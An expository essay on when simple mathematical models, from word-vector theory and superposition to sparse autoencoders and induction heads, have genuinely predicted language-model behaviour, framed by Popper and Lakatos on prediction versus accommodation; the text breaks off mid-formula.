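# When simple mathematical models have predicted the behavior of language models

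## Language models, simple models of them, and what counts as a prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible continuation. The company Meta trained one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, on more than 15 trillion pieces of text, and it has 405 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters. Nobody can follow that many numbers one at a time, so researchers often describe language models with much smaller mathematical models, some with only two or three quantities. Researchers have used a few of these to predict, before any experiment, something that large models later did. Others have failed or have only matched known facts. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how a language model works and a standard for what counts as a prediction.

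### From tokens to loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are roughly whole words, but other languages use more tokens per word. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Given the tokens so far (the context), the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, often about 100,000 tokens, to come next. In the textbook's example, after the context "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

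The network does not compute the probabilities directly. It first gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them. For token i with logit z_i,

p(i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3) + …]

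Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials then add up to 11.11.

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | −0.41 |
| the | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | −1.41 |
| your | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | −2.41 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. Within one context it differs from the logit only by a constant, here 2.41. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because only the gaps between logits matter. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) removes this ambiguity by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary, which would turn the three logits into 1, 0 and −1.

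Loss measures how well the probabilities match real text. For a single position, it is the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next, so the loss is 0.41 if that token was "all" and 2.41 if it was "your". Researchers average this over many positions. If the context appeared three times in a text, followed twice by "all" and once by "the", the average loss would be 0.74. A network that gave each of the three tokens a probability of one third would have a loss of 1.10 every time. Lower is better, but a network can't reach zero on ordinary text, since a sentence rarely has only one possible continuation. The mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a passage letter by letter, and in the sample that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, the player needed more corrections at the beginnings of words, where more continuations are possible.

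### Inside the network, and how developers train it

The standard design for a large language model is the transformer. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in large models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector at each position and adds it to that vector. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. A layer contains several attention heads and a feedforward part. An attention head compares the vector at the current position with those at earlier positions, gives each position a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the current stream. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology (2025) describe this as moving information from one token's stream into another's. In some trained networks, particular heads link a direct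 object to its verb. The feedforward part works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary by multiplying the final vector, entry by entry, with a vector stored for that token and adding up the products.

Training sets the parameters, and Jurafsky and Martin divide it into four stages. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the loss. Developers then fine-tune the resulting base model, again by next-token prediction, on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one chosen and one rejected by a person or another language model, and makes the chosen kind more likely. The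 last stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions to tasks with a clear right answer, such as mathematics problems. Because the last two stages train for something other than predicting a fixed text, a theory built on next-token prediction may describe a base model well but the finished product badly.

### Three kinds of simple model

A simple model of a language model is a mathematical description that keeps a few quantities, drops the rest, and is easy enough to solve or fit to data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such descriptions are feasible because experimenters can record every weight and activation in a neural network, and the difficulty is that the interactions among them are too complex to analyse directly. The survey separates simple empirical laws, solvable settings and simplifying limits,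 and compares each with a tool of physics. The same division works for language models with one addition.

Some simple models are curves fitted to data. Researchers train a range of small networks, notice that a quantity follows a smooth curve, and extend the curve to networks they have not yet built. The best-known examples are scaling laws, formulas (usually power laws) that relate loss to model size, data and computing power. They are somewhat like Kepler's laws, which described the planets' orbits before anyone could derive them. A fitted curve can be very accurate even if no one knows why it holds, but researchers cannot tell from the fit alone where it will stop holding.

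A solvable toy system is a simplified model, such as a network without the nonlinear steps that real networks contain, whose behavior a theorist can work out exactly. Simon and colleagues liken such systems to the hydrogen atom in physics. Every result follows from stated assumptions, so a toy system can explain a behavior as well as predict it. But the results may not hold for real networks, because the behavior may depend on something the theorist left out.

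The remaining kind is a theorem. It may describe what networks approach as some quantity, such as their width, grows without end, or it may set a bound on what any network of a certain design can do, however well trained. One such bound, called the softmax bottleneck, follows from how a transformer computes logits. If the final vector has d entries, the logits for the whole vocabulary can vary in at most d independent ways across contexts, even when the vocabulary is far larger than d. A correct theorem can still be irrelevant, either because real networks do not meet its conditions or because the bound is so loose that they never come near it. Simon and colleagues put accurate predictions of average behavior ahead of rigorous guarantees about the worst case, and that seems right for forecasting what a particular language model will do.

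Many proposals mix these kinds. For instance, researchers may derive the shape of a curve from a toy system, then take the constants from measurements.

### Prediction and after-the-fact explanation

Two hypothetical researchers, Ruth and Tom, study how well a language model looks up a phone number in a list. It answers correctly 95 percent of the time when the list has 10 entries and 91 percent when it has 20. Ruth supposes that the wanted entry competes with all the others, so accuracy on a list of n entries should be k / (k + n) for some constant k. Both measurements fit k = 200. Before testing a list of 200 entries, she writes down that accuracy will be 50 percent. The test gives 52. Tom tests the long lists first, sees the 52 percent, and then arrives at the same formula and explanation.

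The two formulas are identical, but Ruth made her prediction in advance, and a result of 15 percent would have contradicted it. Tom would have fitted a different curve to that result, perhaps with an extra term for confusion in long lists, and his explanation would have sounded just as good.

The philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories*, traced his interest in this difference to Vienna in 1919. He had told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, and Adler explained it easily, without having seen the child. Popper came to see this ease as a weakness. Adler's theory could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one, so neither man was evidence for it. By contrast, Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of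 place, and photographs taken during an eclipse could have shown that they did not. Popper concluded that confirmations count only when they come from "risky predictions", where people without the theory would have expected a different result.

In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Imre Lakatos (1973) agreed with Popper that prediction is valuable but thought him too quick to reject theories. Scientists keep working with theories that have known anomalies, and Lakatos thought they were often right to. He looked for research programmes that lead to novel facts, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate the return of a comet, which came back after both men had died. He called a programme degenerating if scientists only adjusted it to fit facts already known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he later loosened his idea of novelty by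 accepting his colleague Elie Zahar's proposal that an already known fact can count if the core of the theory was not devised to explain it. For example, astronomers had known about the slow shift in Mercury's orbit for nearly a century when Einstein's theory yielded it as a by-product. Theorists of machine learning are in the same position whenever they derive a number that experimenters have already published, which is less than Ruth did but more than Tom did.

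Some philosophers deny that timing matters. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that a hypothesis proposed before the data usually has other grounds, and that those grounds support it, not its timing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out several replies. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin flips, recites them and guesses the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 before the coin is tossed and gets the first 99 right. The second person's guess about the hundredth flip deserves more trust, because 99 lucky calls are so improbable that some reliable method must be behind them. On this view, an early date matters only as a sign of something else. Fitting known data is not always suspect, either. Deborah Mayo's example is the average test score of a class,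 which is computed entirely from the data and is still completely reliable.

### Five questions to ask of each case

If timing is a sign of other virtues, it makes sense to look for those virtues directly.

How much a theorist has predicted depends on what was fixed before the test. Ruth had fixed both the formula and the constant. A theorist who fixes only the general shape of a curve, and fits its constants to the results in question, has predicted much less. When the record does not show whether known results influenced a theory, Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, suggest presuming that the results did, and giving the theory the smaller credit due for fitting known evidence.

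Ruth's formula had one free parameter, k. If Tom had used a curve with five, he could have fitted almost any five measurements, including their random error, but the curve would probably have predicted a sixth badly. Statisticians call this overfitting, and the Akaike Information Criterion corrects for it by subtracting the number of free parameters from the log-likelihood of the data, which measures fit. The philosopher John Worrall argues that evidence used to set a free parameter supports the version of the theory with that parameter value, provided there are independent reasons to believe the core idea, but by itself typically gives the core idea no support. Ruth used one of her two early measurements to set k, so only the other was any check on the idea of competition.

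A correct prediction is stronger evidence for a formula when naive baselines would have got it wrong. For a list of 200 entries, a straight line through Ruth's first two points gives 19 percent, and assuming that nothing changes after 20 entries gives 91 percent. The measured value was 52 percent, far from both, so the success of her formula is real evidence for it. If she had tested a list of 25 entries, her formula and the straight line would both have given 89 percent and the no-change assumption 91 percent, so a correct prediction would have been almost no evidence for her formula. This comparison applies Lakatos's requirement that a theory gets no credit for predicting what a rival theory or common sense would have predicted anyway.

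Predictions differ in how far the test is from the setting in which the researchers built the simple model. Ruth tested lists ten times as long, but kept the same language model and task. Testing a network from another developer, or the same network after reinforcement learning, would have been a bigger step. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for the simple model when the test is further from the original setting, but a failed one is harder to interpret, because the formula may still hold where Ruth first fitted it. Simon and colleagues want theories of deep learning to state their limits openly, as physicists do when they teach each branch of mechanics together with the conditions under which it fails.

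It matters whether a failed prediction would have counted against the model. Researchers can always excuse a simple model's failure, since everyone agrees that such models leave things out. Popper complained of theorists who add an assumption to a refuted idea just to save it, and the best protection is for researchers to name beforehand a result that would make them give the idea up. Lakatos would allow a young research programme more time, which is sensible, up to a point, in a field this new. If accuracy on the long lists had been 15 percent, Ruth could have kept the idea of competition and added that similar names interfere with one another. The repaired formula would deserve attention if it also implied that lists of very different names give higher accuracy, and she then tested this.

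## Concepts as directions: from word vectors to superposition

Researchers at Google trained small networks to predict which words appear near which others, and the networks learned a vector of a few hundred numbers for each word. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) reports that simple arithmetic on these vectors could capture relationships between words, which surprised the researchers. Subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", as if gender had its own direction.

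They wrote 8,869 such questions about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) and 10,675 about grammar (great is to greater as tough is to what?). Skip-gram, their best network on meaning, correctly answered 55 percent of the meaning questions and 59 percent of the grammar questions, with synonyms counted as mistakes. The search for the nearest word left out the words in the question, which makes the arithmetic look more accurate than it is. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) reports that reversing an analogy substantially changed the accuracy, although both versions use the same difference between word vectors, and that questions about plurals may be answered correctly only because plurals lie close to their singulars. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, replaced the test with two stricter measures and still found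 regularities in several popular sets of word vectors, so the effect is real, though weaker than the famous example suggests.

### Deriving the arrows

A popular training method, skip-gram with negative sampling, learns a vector w for each word and a separate vector c for each word in its role as a neighbor. It scores a pair by the inner product w · c, the same multiply-and-add operation that produces a transformer's logits. For every pair from real text, the training program draws k random pairs, and the network learns to score the real ones higher. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, supposed that the vectors are long enough for the network to set every score independently. They then differentiated the training objective with respect to a single score, set the result to zero, and obtained

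w · c = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ] − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is zero when they appear together exactly as often as they would by chance. If "ski" and "December" appeared together eight times as often as that, their PMI would be 2.08, and with k = 5 their score should be 0.47.

The formula has no constants to fit, since the experimenter chooses k. On English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, vectors of 1,000 entries came within 6 to 7 percent of the best possible value of the objective, while vectors of 100 entries missed it by as much as 39 percent. Levy and Goldberg also tested the table of PMI values directly, shifted by log k and with negative entries replaced by zero. The table reached the optimum almost exactly but solved at most 47 percent of grammatical analogies, compared with 63 percent for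 the trained vectors. The derivation therefore identifies the quantity that training approximates, but it does not explain why short vectors are good at analogies despite approximating that quantity badly.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, started instead from an account of how text arises. A point c, standing for the current topic, drifts slowly over a sphere in d dimensions. At each step the text gains a word w with probability

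p(w | c) = exp(c · v_w) / Z_c

which is softmax with the sum over all words written as Z_c. Apart from log Z_c, the log-probability of a word is an inner product, an idea that Golowich, Liu and Shetty later carried over to whole sequences of tokens. Arora and colleagues also assumed that word vectors spread evenly in all directions, a property called isotropy. Z_c is then nearly the same for every topic, and can be treated as a constant Z.

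Two neighboring words w and w′ share almost the same topic, so the probability of seeing both is the average of exp(c · (v_w + v_w′)) / Z² over all topics. For a random c, the exponent follows nearly a bell curve around zero with variance |v_w + v_w′|² / d, and the average of the exponential of such a quantity is the exponential of half its variance. Hence

log p(w, w′) ≈ |v_w + v_w′|² / 2d − 2 log Z

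log p(w) ≈ |v_w|² / 2d − log Z

PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d

The last line follows by subtraction, and it holds for short vectors, which Levy and Goldberg's argument did not cover. To get analogies, Arora and colleagues borrowed the assumption that, for any third word, the ratio of its frequency near "king" to its frequency near "queen" is roughly the same as the ratio for "man" and "woman". Each third word then gives one equation for the vector from "queen" to "king". Because there are 68,430 words and only a few hundred unknowns, most of the error cancels. For 300 dimensions, according to the theorem, the relative error falls to about 7 percent of its original size. Without this cancellation, the PMI formula's average error of 17 percent would be enough to ruin the arithmetic.

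The analogies were already known, but some of the model's other consequences were new. Arora and colleagues picked 1,000 random topics and found that Z_c mostly stayed within 10 percent of its average. The squared length of a word's vector rose with the logarithm of its frequency, with a correlation of 0.75. For each type of analogy, the differences between paired words' vectors had an average cosine of 0.51 with one shared direction and only about 0.04 with the next best. The result about lengths is the weakest evidence, because the team trained its vectors on an objective derived from the first formula, and the correlation was much weaker in vectors trained in other ways. Z_c was also nearly constant in vectors produced by other groups' methods, so that result is stronger evidence.

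The isotropy assumption held up less well. Arora and colleagues checked it by comparing the typical spread of their vectors with the spread in the narrowest direction, and accepted the resulting ratio of about 3 as a small constant. They also accepted a ratio of 10 for one of the rival methods, so the check was lenient. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, point out that perfect isotropy would give the PMI table d equal eigenvalues (the strengths of its independent patterns), whereas the real ones vary widely. In their replacement model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute multiplies the chance of co-occurrence by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the PMI table has no more than d + 1 independent patterns for d attributes, and "king" − "man"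 + "woman" equals "queen" exactly. The same assumption explains why analogies work better with PMI than with the raw ratios, and why they still work when an experimenter deletes every co-occurrence of the paired words from the corpus. Both facts were already known, so the model did not predict them, but it explains several facts with one assumption.

### The linear representation hypothesis

In a transformer, the vector at each position depends on the whole context, so results proved about word vectors need not carry over. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that they do, and that large models encode high-level concepts as directions. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) noticed that people meant three different things by it. Some meant that vector differences like "queen" minus "king" all lie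 along one line, some that a linear formula can recover a concept from the network's activations, and some that adding a vector to the activations can change the concept.

They define a concept by pairs of outputs that differ only in that respect, such as king/queen and man/woman. Write λ for the network's final vector for a context and γ(y) for the stored vector of the output word y, so that the logit of y is λ · γ(y). The concept has a linear representation among the outputs if γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and every other such difference are positive multiples of one vector g. Reading the concept off is then simple algebra, since softmax makes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal to

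λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α λ · g

for some positive number α. A similar definition for pairs of contexts ("He is the monarch", "She is the monarch") yields a vector that, when added to λ, raises the odds of the feminine word and leaves the odds of French over English alone. These are theorems. What experiments have to settle is whether the directions exist.

Training does not determine whether two concept directions are at right angles, because one can stretch all the γ vectors along one direction and shrink the λ vectors to match without changing any probability. Park and colleagues therefore chose a measure of angle that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, as gender and language can, and estimated it from the spread of the γ vectors. Their experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 supported the choice. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language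 Models* reports the same perpendicularity practically everywhere, including where it should not occur. If so, it is poor evidence for the theory. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the original definitions to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal.

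### The Othello network

One of the clearest tests of the hypothesis used a small network trained on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves to predict legal next moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's activations as input, to recover what was on each square. A nonlinear probe succeeded but a linear one did not, so they concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

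The linear hypothesis predicted the opposite, since the network plainly used the board. Either the hypothesis was false for this network, or Li and colleagues had probed for the wrong concept. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white".

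| Probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, on an untrained network | 37% |
| Most common state of each square at that move | 61.8% |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

The score for colors is low because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for black would have to reverse its direction at every move, which it can't do. A nonlinear probe can work out the color by combining whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is.

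A probe might detect information that the network never uses, so Nanda and colleagues also edited the board. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' more elaborate nonlinear edits. They also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda estimated that the core results took about 20 hours, so the hypothesis was at least useful for deciding where to look.

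The linear representation hypothesis correctly predicted that the network would have some linear code for the Othello board, despite published evidence against one. It did not predict that the code would use "mine" and "yours", and a researcher who can redefine a concept until a linear probe works has a lot of freedom to find a fit. The edits partly address this concern, because a probe direction found by luck would not control the moves. The account is still incomplete. From about move 30, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, perhaps because a crowded board allows shortcuts.

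### Five features in two dimensions

If each concept needs its own perpendicular direction, a network whose vectors have 4,096 entries can hold only 4,096 concepts, which seems far too few. Arora and colleagues had already found that the vector for an ambiguous word like "bank" is a sum of vectors for its separate senses. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used a network small enough to show how concepts in general could share a vector.

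The network's input is a list of features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a shorter one, then estimates the original from it. If there are five features and the shorter list has two numbers, each feature has an arrow in the plane. The network multiplies each arrow by its feature's value, adds the results, and keeps only the resulting point. To estimate a feature's value, it takes the inner product of that point with the feature's arrow, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero.

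When all five features are always present, the network keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, it stores four of them, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 percent it stores all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighboring arrows are then 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. For arrows of length 1 and features with a value of 1, the scores before the bias are:

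| Feature | Direction | Only feature 1 present | Features 1 and 3 present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When feature 1 occurs alone, a bias of −0.31 removes the false scores for its neighbors. The bias also lowers feature 1's own score, but slightly longer arrows would bring it back up to 1. When features 1 and 3 occur together, the network's output shows feature 2, which is absent. Whether the extra storage is worth such errors depends on sparsity. If each feature is absent 90 percent of the time, only 8 percent of inputs contain two or more features, so collisions are rare enough for the extra storage to be worthwhile.

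Superposition is this storage of more features than there are dimensions, and it gets cheaper as the space grows. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by less than 0.02, so there is room for far more than 4,096 nearly perpendicular arrows. (Theorists have since used the same crowding to derive scaling laws.)

The toy model implied that if a real network's activations are sums of a few directions from a large, crowded set, a method that looks for sparse combinations should recover those directions. People should also find them easier to understand than single neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggested this kind of search before anyone had tried it on a large language model. Their prediction was loose, since they didn't estimate how many directions there would be or how much of the activations those directions would account for.

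### What sparse autoencoders found

The search uses a sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation vector, computes a strength for each of a large number of candidate features, and rebuilds the vector as the sum of the features' directions, each scaled by its strength. Training lowers the reconstruction error while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most strengths at zero. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. People found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

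In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended this work to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, training dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When the researchers set its activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

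The discovery of so many readable features is a success for the toy model, though autoencoders find some even in untrained networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and got scores on automated interpretability tests similar to those for trained transformers. A readable feature may therefore reflect a pattern in the text rather than something the network learned. Experiments that change the model's behavior, such as the bridge experiment, are better evidence that the network learned a feature.

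The dictionaries were also incomplete. About 65 percent of the 34 million features never activated, and although Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructed ones, its loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that they mostly have high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. About half of the error was a linear function of the original activations, and the rest may not consist of sparse linear features.

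Training for sparsity causes another failure, called absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect a word's first letter. They found one for words starting with S that failed on certain words, such as "short". Sparsity favors one feature that covers both the word and its first letter over a separate feature for each. So the feature for "short" takes on the letter's direction, and the general feature stops responding to that word. Such exceptions are hard to guess from the general feature's other examples. Newer designs that train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones reduce absorption. The toy model did not predict this failure because its features occur independently, whereas "short" always starts with S.

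In 2025 several groups tested whether the features were useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on autoencoder features with simpler methods on 113 datasets, including cases with little data or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used probes to detect prompts with harmful intent. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, where probes on autoencoder features did clearly worse. The team then gave autoencoders lower priority. Defenders answered that autoencoders are for finding concepts nobody has thought of, whereas a probe needs someone to name the concept first. That seems a fair reply, but it gives up the hope that autoencoder features would also make better probes for known concepts. A linear probe that works well is still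 evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, even when it outperforms the feature dictionaries that researchers built on that hypothesis.

### Circles and curves

Language models represent some concepts in more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. When they moved a model's activations around the circle, its answers to questions like "Two days from Monday is" changed to match, which showed that the model was using the circle. Other researchers found that models represent numbers along a helix. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which reviews these cases, it is unsettled whether the odd geometry in autoencoder features comes from the models or from the autoencoders.

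Defenders of linearity can reply that a circle lies in a plane, and that a model could still add together vectors from many such planes. They would keep superposition but give up the claim that each concept is one direction. Their revised account could also fit almost any shape, unless someone can work out in advance which concepts get which shapes.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the geometry of concepts such as months from word co-occurrence. If how often two months appear together depends only on the gap between them, so that March and May are related as June and August are, then each row of the months' table of PMI values is the row above it shifted by one place. The independent patterns of any such table are sine and cosine waves, and the strongest pair completes one cycle a year. A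 month's first two coordinates are therefore the cosine and sine of its place in the year, which puts the months on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples. Historical years don't repeat in a cycle as months do, so they form an open curve. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the gap in time, as it roughly does in real text, a single fitted constant determines the sizes of all the waves.

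The circles and ripples were already known, but Karkada and colleagues derived two further predictions. Plotting any two coordinates against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the looping figure that two sine waves make. The squared error of a linear probe for the year should also fall at a particular rate as the probe uses more coordinates. Both predictions held for word vectors trained on Wikipedia. The proofs cover only word vectors, but the predicted shapes also matched the internal representations of large language models.

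The simplest version of the theory predicts that the circle of months will vanish if every co-occurrence of two months is removed from the table. Karkada and colleagues removed them, and the circle remained. They suggested that other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", also carry information about the time of year. Consistent with this, a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The theory still doesn't account for context. For example, "May" is both a month and a verb, and in a large model the months form a better circle in later layers if the prompt makes clear which meaning is intended.

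*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the derivation to other symmetries, including those of major and minor chords, where it yields the circle of fifths from music theory. The shape of a representation does not by itself show how a model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues had found a language model that uses a curved representation of character counts to decide where to break a line. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen model also places numbers on a curve, but compares two numbers using straight directions.

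## Induction heads and other accounts of learning from the prompt

Directions and circles describe how a language model stores information at one position. To predict the next token, the model also needs information from earlier positions, which attention heads bring forward. This makes in-context learning possible, in which a model does a task better when the prompt contains a few worked examples, although its weights stay the same. Theorists have proposed three simple models of this ability. One is a copying mechanism found in a two-layer transformer, and the other two treat in-context learning as gradient descent and as Bayesian inference.

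### Transformers with only attention

At the company Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, removed the feedforward parts from the transformer and studied what was left in networks of one and two layers. This is a drastic cut, since the feedforward parts hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. In return, the algebra becomes manageable, because every logit is then a sum of separate contributions. In a one-layer network whose current token is b, the logit of a possible next token c is

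logit(c) = D(b, c) + Σ_h Σ_s a_h(b, s) · E_h(s, c)

where h runs over the heads and s over the tokens so far. D records which tokens tend to follow b. The attention weight a_h is how strongly head h attends from b to s, and E_h is how much attending to s raises the score of c. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table E_h has 2.5 billion entries, so a researcher can look up any part of the network's behavior but can't survey the whole.

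The formula implies that heads will make a certain kind of error. If one head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at", because its attention weights do not depend on c and its table E_h does not depend on b. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

In their one-layer network, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, raising the probability of whatever tokens they attended to. But such a head selects a token to copy based on the token itself, without information about what came before it.

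### How an induction head works

In a two-layer network, the second layer can use the first layer's output. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks used this mainly to form what they called induction heads. In the sequence "blue fox runs blue fox", with each word as one token, a head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and adds a record of that previous token to the current token's residual stream.

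| Position | Token | Predecessor recorded by the first head | Does the record match the current token, "fox"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none | no |
| 2 | fox | blue | no |
| 3 | runs | fox | yes |
| 4 | blue | runs | no |
| 5 (current) | fox | blue | no |

The induction head, in the second layer, compares "fox" with these records. Only position 3 matches, so the head attends there and copies "runs" by raising its logit. If the head compared "fox" with the tokens themselves, it would attend to position 2 and copy "fox". An ordinary one-layer network cannot do this, because the stream at position 3 contains nothing about "fox" when the network's heads compute where to attend.

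Since the rule does not depend on what the tokens are, it should work on random ones. Elhage and colleagues gave the network a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so the statistics of English could not help, and the heads attended where the rule predicts. They then checked the weights. If the account is right, the second head's matching should favor identical tokens, and its output should favor the token it attends to. All the induction heads had both properties, although the team had selected them only for their strong connection to the first layer.

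An induction head can split its attention between the matching position and the others. If the matching position gets an attention score of 5 and the other four get 0, softmax puts 97 percent of the attention on "runs". With a score of 1, it puts 40 percent there and 30 percent each on "blue" and "fox", which mixes the copying rule with a count of how often each token has appeared. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can blend longer and shorter matches this way, much as engineers did by hand in older language models based on counts of word sequences.

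### The claim about large models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. They suggested that large models use a looser form of the rule, matching similar tokens instead of identical ones. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This measure includes any benefit from earlier text, whether or not that text contains worked examples.

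"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers, from one-layer networks to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In those with more than one layer, the gap in loss between early and late tokens in the context grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. For the large models, this was perhaps 1 to 2 percent of the way through training. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer networks developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

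The change also produced the errors that copying would cause. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, networks got better at completing "Dursley" when it had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head blend the vector it uses for matching at one position with the vector from the position before:

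new k_j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1)

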